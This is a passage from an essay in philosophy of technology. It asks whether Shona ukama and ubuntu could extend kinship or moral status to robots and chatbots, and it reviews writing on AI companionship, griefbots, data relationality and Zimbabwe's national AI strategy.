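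**Ancestry** seems to fit the simulation best, but Shona ancestors are dead people who continue to act. Nhemachena interviewed a mhondoro, a clan ancestor responsible for rain, who spoke through a medium he possessed. The mhondoro said he had been present at an earlier interview with the medium and had told her what to say. According to the medium, he came only in the early morning and from evening onwards, whereas a simulation answers whenever somebody opens the app.

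A believer might reply that the grandmother's spirit sometimes speaks through the simulation. In that case the relative would be the grandmother, not the simulation she speaks through. Healers and mediums in Buhera said that a mhondoro can appear as a python, an eagle or a baboon, but villagers didn't therefore regard these animals as human.

Machines could most easily be included in ukama through the use of kinship terms as a courtesy. Noreen called Nhemachena "my son" and he called her mother, although she had at first suspected he was a spy and had asked her ancestors about him. He brought her snuff from Harare, and she gave him food. Unrelated members of the local churches likewise called one another father, mother, brother and sister. Children could easily start calling a household robot sekuru (grandfather or uncle), and nothing in the custom clearly forbids it.

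This would show that the family had given the robot a place in the household. They might have duties to speak to it politely and to stop visitors from kicking it, and a neighbour who smashed it would insult the family. But these could all be duties to the family. Noreen did not give her visitor moral status by calling him her son, since it would already have been wrong to poison his food when she thought he was a spy.

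Courtesy terms between people also involve give and take. A chatbot can call a user "my son" on request, and do the same for thousands of others, without giving anything up. The proverb that eating together completes a relationship is another obstacle to including machines, even if it isn't strictly about food. A robot can serve a meal, but it has no food of its own to share and doesn't go hungry when others eat.

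Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would object that moral status emerges from the relationship rather than existing before it. But their view has trouble with cases where people stop treating someone as a relative. An elderly villager called Ruru told Nhemachena that people she regarded as hama had taken her cow for slaughter during the 2008 election violence. If her moral status came from being treated as kin, they would have reduced it by robbing her, and she would have had less to complain about.

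### Persons, things and familiars

Shona distinguishes munhu, a person or human being, from chinhu, a thing. A robot would ordinarily be a chinhu. This does not settle whether it could be a hama, or relative, because the Hera have a mountain as a hama, and a mountain is also a thing. Munhu is not simply the name of a species either, since speakers can deny the word to a badly behaved human being without meaning that the person is a chinhu.

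The chikwambo is a harder case. Nhemachena defines it as the spirit of a dead person that somebody raises to produce a sorcerer's familiar, or the things a sorcerer uses to harm others from a distance. Like a robot, it is a servant that somebody has made. It has relations with its maker, its victims and the dead person it comes from, so it is more closely linked to human ancestry than any machine is. Yet people fear it and would probably not welcome it as hama. If relatedness alone were enough for moral consideration, a chikwambo would have a stronger claim to it than a robot.

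A defender could reply that only good relations count. Nhemachena makes a similar point about a family troubled by ngozi, for whom the quality of a connection mattered, not just its existence. But a robot's status would then depend on how its owner used it, so a robot that helped in a nursing home would deserve consideration while an identical one used for burglary would not.

Perhaps a chikwambo does matter morally, and the sorcerer wrongs the dead person by forcing their spirit to serve. This is speculation, not a reported Shona belief. If it is right, a company that made the simulated grandmother might also wrong the dead woman, though not the software, by making a servant out of what she left behind.

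Khoza and Ngqula, in *Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to the tokoloshe, a small, malevolent creature in southern African folklore that changes shape and enters homes unnoticed. AI also enters homes and workplaces in ways that people struggle to understand, and both can bring fortune or harm, depending on who controls them. Khoza and Ngqula worry mainly that miners, farm workers and fast-food staff will lose their jobs in South Africa, where unemployment was 32.6% in the second quarter of 2023.

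They call the comparison a metaphor without direct evidence behind it, and they don't use it to argue about AI's moral status. The tokoloshe they describe is mainly a Zulu figure, so we can learn little about ukama from it. But it is a useful reminder that people may fear a servant because of who controls it.

### Other routes from nature to machines

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to argue that people should treat AI as kin rather than as a tool or slave. They stress that they don't speak for their communities. The Hawaiian section proposes that people treat AI as they should treat the land, which nourishes them.

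The Cree part resembles courtesy kinship. Archer Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a keeper of the Cree language, whether Cree people would accept AI into their circle of kinship. Goulet immediately explained how to address it. An AI younger than the speaker, for example, would be nisîmis, a younger brother or sister. When asked whether he would accept one himself, he said "yes, but with a proviso", and observed that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He expected many Cree people to refuse. Pechawis also hosted a dinner party with guests from several Indigenous nations, and most of them opposed the idea, some vehemently.

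Goulet's proviso is helpful because it allows kin to have different claims. A defender of ukama could likewise say that the child and the robot are kin with different claims, but would still have to explain what the robot's claim was. Cree grammar also makes it easier to include machines. It classes everything as animate or inanimate, but a toy can become animate while a child plays with it, and a record player is animate though a radio is not. The Shona contrast between munhu and chinhu offers no obvious equivalent.

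Suzanne Kite's Lakota argument starts from the materials in machines. She holds that stones are ancestors that know things and want to help. Because computers contain materials from the earth, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with stones and mines. In her view, humans cannot create spirits, but a machine might already contain one that came from elsewhere.

This resembles the case of Gombe Mountain, but Noreen called the mountain hama because of the people buried in it. Metal mined there would not obviously be kin, and a robot made from that metal even less so. If stones everywhere have spirits, the argument doesn't depend on graves, but it applies to a metal spoon as much as to a robot. Kite might accept this, since the Lakota argument isn't meant to decide which entities are intelligent enough to deserve relationships.

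In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) considers rights for machines by looking at the law on animals and nature. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gave rights to nature, and New Zealand has recognised rights of the Whanganui River. Gellers finds kinship promising because it doesn't put humans at the centre, but not enough by itself. Cultures understand kinship differently, so courts may not know whose version to use, and judges unfamiliar with these traditions may fall back on human interests.

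Gellers finds no other single criterion sufficient either, and proposes weighing several together, including a being's mental life, autonomy, physical form, social and ecological setting, and the practical reasons for making it a legal person. The framework sets no minimum score. A robot's status therefore doesn't depend on one disputed property, but two judges could weigh the criteria differently for the same robot, and the framework offers no way to tell which of them was wrong.

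Gellers also rejects the division between natural and artificial things. If that is right, being made by people does not by itself exclude robots from ukama. But this only removes an objection to including them. Robots would then be in the same position as lakes, and Turner's argument did not show that people owe anything to a lake.

Gellers points out that legal status is easier to obtain, because legal systems have already granted personhood to corporations, ships and Hindu idols for practical reasons. A Zimbabwean court could in principle do the same for a care robot, perhaps to settle who pays when it injures a patient, without deciding whether the robot was a relative (hama).

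## What relational ethics asks of people who build and use AI

Many writers on ubuntu and AI use relational ethics to work out what people owe one another when they build and use machines. They either set aside the question of whether a machine could be a person or answer that it could not.

### Mhlambi on automated decisions

Sabelo Mhlambi took this approach in *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 paper for the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at Harvard. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the same title (2020), the paper's thesis is that the harms of AI, especially of automated decisions, violate ubuntu's relational personhood and its "relational model of the universe". Mhlambi rejects the belief that being rational makes somebody a person. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that, for Mhlambi, the mark of a person is the effort to emphasise relations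 between humans.

If a program refuses a farmer a loan, a relational view of the harm includes the relatives and neighbours who would have shared the harvest, and the fact that the farmer had nobody to plead with. On a view that reasoning is what matters most about people, a program that reasons better than a loan officer looks like an improvement on the officer.

A relational model of the universe seems to reach beyond living people. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* extends relatedness to past and future generations, and warns that this view may not fully fit with the individual rights from which UNESCO's advisers started. The view comes close to Murove's ukama, although both works argue from ubuntu.

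Mhlambi said in an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that building AI in this way would often be slow, because it takes time to find fairness and consensus, and that builders should focus on the dignity of everyone affected. A company with millions of users cannot seek consensus at a meeting, as a village can, so it would need a rule for who speaks for those users and what happens when they disagree.

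### Naidoo on chatbots

*Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* (Naidoo, 2026) discusses conversations with chatbots. A chatbot can apologise, console and remember what a lonely student said a few minutes earlier, but as Naidoo writes in an article that Stuff republished, it does not share the student's life. It cannot be vulnerable in return, forgive anyone or be changed by the exchange. People also cannot hold it to account as a person, the way neighbours can hold one another to a promise. They can only complain to the company that runs it.

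A chatbot's user feels heard without having to listen. Naidoo's second worry, raised in ITWeb, is that people who get used to this may come to expect less of one another and avoid the misunderstanding, compromise and repair that human relationships involve.

The argument that talking to chatbots forms bad habits for friendship is strongest when it focuses on their lack of needs. One-sidedness alone can't be the problem, since parents talk to babies who cannot understand them, and nobody thinks this makes the parents worse friends. But babies need feeding at three in the morning, while a chatbot is never hungry or in mourning, so its user never has to put it first. This version of the argument doesn't depend on whether the chatbot feels anything.

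Naidoo also asks who will end up talking to machines. Banks, shops and phone companies increasingly answer customers with chatbots. People with more resources can often still reach a human, while others have to make do with the automated system. Naidoo calls this "relational apartheid", warning that South Africa's old inequalities could return as unequal access to human attention rather than as legal separation. Naidoo mentions that the software company Salesforce has cut thousands of support jobs as AI agents have taken on more of its customer conversations, but cautions against attributing all the cuts to AI.

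A critic could reply that a poor patient is better off with a counselling chatbot than with no counselling. Naidoo accepts that such tools may sometimes help, but fears that people will come to regard the arrangement as normal. A clinic that has a chatbot may stop trying to hire a counsellor. Many people would also rather check a bank balance without talking to anyone. The important thing is whether people who want to reach a human can do so, and a regulator could measure that.

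Finally, Naidoo criticises attempts to "encode" ubuntu in AI. Naidoo argues that designers can build systems that support communities and work in African languages, but that treating a system as having ubuntu itself misunderstands both what persons are and the history of the tradition. Jecker and colleagues appear to disagree, since they count Klara as a person, but Klara is fictional and Naidoo is writing about chatbots that exist now, so they could both be right. The appeal to history is weak on its own, because a community can take in immigrants who have no share in its past. Naidoo therefore has to rely on the claim that a machine cannot take part in a community's life from now on.

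### Friedman on humanoid robots

Friedman's *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022) makes a similar case about robots that look and act like people. Her main example is Chuck, a Texan in the 2019 documentary *Hi AI!*, who shares morning coffee, campfires and a road trip with a sex robot called Harmony as if they were becoming a couple.

Friedman argues that people become fully human, in ubuntu's moral sense, through humane relations with other human beings. Nobody can have such relations with a robot, he argues, because they require equality, reciprocity and solidarity. The robot Harmony is not Chuck's equal, since people made her for their own use. She imitates affection without feeling it, and she has no emotions to invest in his life. Chuck therefore can't become more fully human through her, and because people have limited time for relationships,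 she may also keep him from people who could help him do so. Friedman follows the philosopher Augustine Shutte in holding that people have a moral obligation to become more fully human, so falling short would be a moral failure as well as a loss.

The first premise requires other human beings, so it already excludes robots. Anyone who thinks Klara could be a person will reject that premise, and Friedman starts from ubuntu without defending it. She also limits her claims to the robots of her time.

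Her point about time is more robust, because it holds whatever robots are like inside. Harmony takes the place of a partner, which television would not do even if Chuck lost as many hours to it.

### Machines that bring people together

The strongest reply to Naidoo and Friedman is that a machine can help people relate to one another. Kaspar, a robot for autistic children, is meant to make them more open to other people. Friedman also cites research in which social robots drew residents of a community for older adults into its shared space and got them talking.

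Friedman answers that even then, people would grow morally through their relations with other people and not through the robot alone. That is true, but Kaspar's defenders can agree, since their argument requires the robot only as a means to those relations. The disagreement is then about whether a particular machine leads people towards others or away from them. Kaspar's own team has worried that children might find the robot more comfortable than people and withdraw further. Friedman also cites a study by Sangseok You and Lionel Robert, in which workers' attachment to robots could split a team into competing subgroups.

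Whether AI should be used to care for old people depends on what it does. According to *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, this use may be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because elders deserve the utmost respect and looking after them builds moral personhood. However, ubuntu also favours care at home and in the community, which AI could make easier. A device that alerts a daughter when her father falls helps her care for him, but one that chats to him so that she needn't visit defeats part of the purpose of that care.

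*Should we communicate with the dead to assuage our grief?* (Wright 2024) defends the use of griefbots, chatbots trained on a dead person's data. After Roman Mazurenko died, his friend Eugenia Kuyda had a griefbot made from his text messages, and asking it for advice eased his friends' grief. Wright grants that such a bot offers only "thin" reciprocity, but argues that ubuntu permits mourners to use it to continue a bond with the dead. The argument uses Metz's secular theory, which sets aside ancestors who guide the living, so it does not show what ukama would permit. Wright also cites the Akan of Ghana, among whom the whole community supports the bereaved. A mourner who talked to the bot instead of accepting that support would lose something Wright values.

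Naidoo accepts that AI could strengthen human relationships under certain conditions:

- Companies should present AI clearly as a tool and not as a companion, especially to children, patients, and old or isolated people.
- In sensitive settings, it should support professionals without replacing them, and people should remain accountable for care, education and justice.
- Institutions should use the time it saves to improve human service, not just to cut labour costs.
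- Communities should have a say in how developers build AI and how institutions use it.

The condition about labelling is probably the weakest. Friedman notes that people respond to humanlike robots as if they were human even when they know the robots aren't, so a label may change little. The condition about saved time is stronger, because anyone can check whether a clinic employs as many nurses one year after installing a chatbot as it did before.

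*We are Because of AI?* (Zhakata, Muchono and colleagues, 2026) explores how guidance from AI affects the identity of adolescents in Zimbabwe in relation to ubuntu. It draws on interviews with three lecturers and on three student focus groups. Many Zimbabwean universities ban AI from assignments and dissertations, often treating its use as plagiarism, while students regard it as a legitimate tool. Some students run AI-written text through "humanisers" to evade detection. Zhakata and colleagues find that students form their identities partly by balancing communal ethics against digital independence, and propose an "Ubuntu-AI Harmonization Model" for education.

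This is a small study of academic work with no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots weaken friendships. It does show a more ordinary relational problem, which is that students who disguise machine-written work deceive their teachers, while a blanket ban gives students a reason to hide even harmless uses from people who could advise them.

### Dehumanisation and data

Nhemachena, Hlabangane and Kaundjua (2020), in *Relationality or Hospitality in Twenty-First Century Research?*, object to relational theories themselves. Colonisers described Africans as little different from animals and machines, without autonomy or property, and used this to justify taking what they wanted. Some current theories hold that relations matter more than the things related, or that there is no firm line between human and nonhuman. Nhemachena and colleagues argue that such theories repeat the insult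 and make it easier to mine people for data, because consent seems unnecessary if people have no boundaries and so nothing to withhold.

Some writers prefer to speak of hospitality, because a host needs a place of their own and the power to decide who enters it. They hold that hunhu distinguishes people from animals and machines, and that a person with hunhu keeps confidences. They support this with the proverb about roofs, which womanist critics distrust. People can use it to protect a family from a data company, but also to protect a violent husband from his wife's complaint. A rule about data would have to give each member of the household a right to speak as well as a right to privacy.

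The article weakens its case with claims, unnecessary to its main objection, that global elites are anxious to put remotely controlled chips and tiny robots into African brains. A better question is whether relational theories are what allows companies to take data. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a dominant, thoroughly individualist model of data governance in which privacy is a personal right and one person's consent makes the collection legitimate. Relational critics point out that data about one person also affects others, so their view can require more consent than the individualist model does.

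The objection mostly does not apply to ukama in the sense of kinship. Mothers-in-law, guests and grandchildren have different claims because they are different people. Nhemachena and colleagues themselves accept a relationality based on hunhu, which they understand as hospitality. The Hera's kinship with Gombe Mountain, for example, gave them some control over what the phone company Econet did there.

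Murove's wider ukama is more open to the objection because it joins human beings to everything else, although he still reserves ubuntu for humans. The CIES abstract is similarly careful when it denies that AI should define humanity. The objection would apply in full to an argument that machines belong in ukama because they are not really different from people. It would not apply to an argument that a machine could be a different kind of relative.

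### Ubuntu in African AI policy

In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) doubts that ubuntu can guide policy at all. The values listed under it, such as solidarity, harmony and consensus, are general and not distinctively African. Its meaning has varied over time and between communities. A developer who reads that a person is a person through others does not learn what to build. It is also not clearly a value of the whole continent. Even South Africa, which mentioned ubuntu in its interim constitution, left it out of the final one.

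Yilma then examined the five African national AI strategies available in English, along with several continental documents. Mauritius's strategy was almost entirely about economic benefits. Egypt's later charter followed international guidelines and highlighted that Egypt was the first Arab or African country to adhere to those of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to circulate OECD and UNESCO guidance, and Rwanda promised guidelines of its own. Yilma found an echo of ubuntu only in Benin's strategy, which lists people, the planet, peace and solidarity among its concerns. Even this echo is doubtful, because the United Nations' development goals also use the words "people, planet, prosperity, peace".

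Yilma concludes that no other national or continental initiative refers to or implies ubuntu. This is an overstatement, because the article quotes the African Union's 2024 strategy, which names ubuntu as a value that future ethics guidelines should respect. But the strategy does not explain how to respect ubuntu, so the complaint about vagueness is still valid.

Ubuntu is vague, but so are "fairness" and "accountability", and lawmakers and courts have spent decades working out what those terms require. Ubuntu may also be missing from a strategy because of who wrote it. Yilma notes that digital ministries led most of the drafting, and suggests that teams including ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics.

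Yilma's finding that African policy rarely mentions ubuntu no longer holds for Zimbabwe. NewsDay's *Minister calls for ‘ubuntu-driven’ AI future* reports a speech in which the technology minister, Tatenda Mavetera, called for an African AI future "rooted in the philosophy of Ubuntu" and warned of "algorithmic neo-colonialism". President Mnangagwa launched the national AI strategy in March 2026. The OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026), an official summary, lists ubuntu among the things that should shape how the country adopts AI.

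The finding that ubuntu lacks practical content still holds. *Implications of Zim's National AI Strategy on freedom of expression*, by the media-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe in The Standard, lists ubuntu among the strategy's objectives, but it is not one of the eight guiding principles. In African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute*, Tashinga Magaya, an AI governance consultant in Harare, asks what the ubuntu remedy is if an algorithm refuses someone a loan. The strategy provides none, and nobody can sue under it because it is not a law. Magaya suggests a statutory right to an explanation, grounded in ubuntu. This would suit the tradition well, since it would oblige somebody to answer to the person refused.

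Without such rights, a government can use communal language to expand its power. The strategy also proposes a "National Reality Check Platform" to verify media reports and official statements. MISA Zimbabwe objects that the strategy doesn't specify who would run the platform or under what safeguards. Prosecutors have already used a law on false data messages against journalists. Edrine Wanyama, writing for the digital-rights organisation CIPESA, notes that Zimbabwe scored zero for governance in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI and has invested in opaque "smart city" surveillance. Nhemachena and colleagues worry mainly about foreign corporations, but their defence of confidentiality applies equally to a state that watches its citizens.

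Ukama might offer clearer guidance on a few questions. Someone's DNA reveals facts about their parents, siblings and children, and a simulated grandmother may draw on messages she wrote to the whole family. An ethic of kinship gives a company a definite reason to consult the hama too before it uses the DNA or the messages. But kinship is a poor guide to most of what an AI law has to settle. A bank and its customers are not relatives, and an official who favoured hama when approving loans would be corrupt. Stretching ukama to cover everyone would make it as vague as ubuntu. Because ukama is a Shona word and Zimbabweans also speak Ndebele, Tonga and other languages, a national policy based on it would invite Gwaravanda's complaint about ubuntu.
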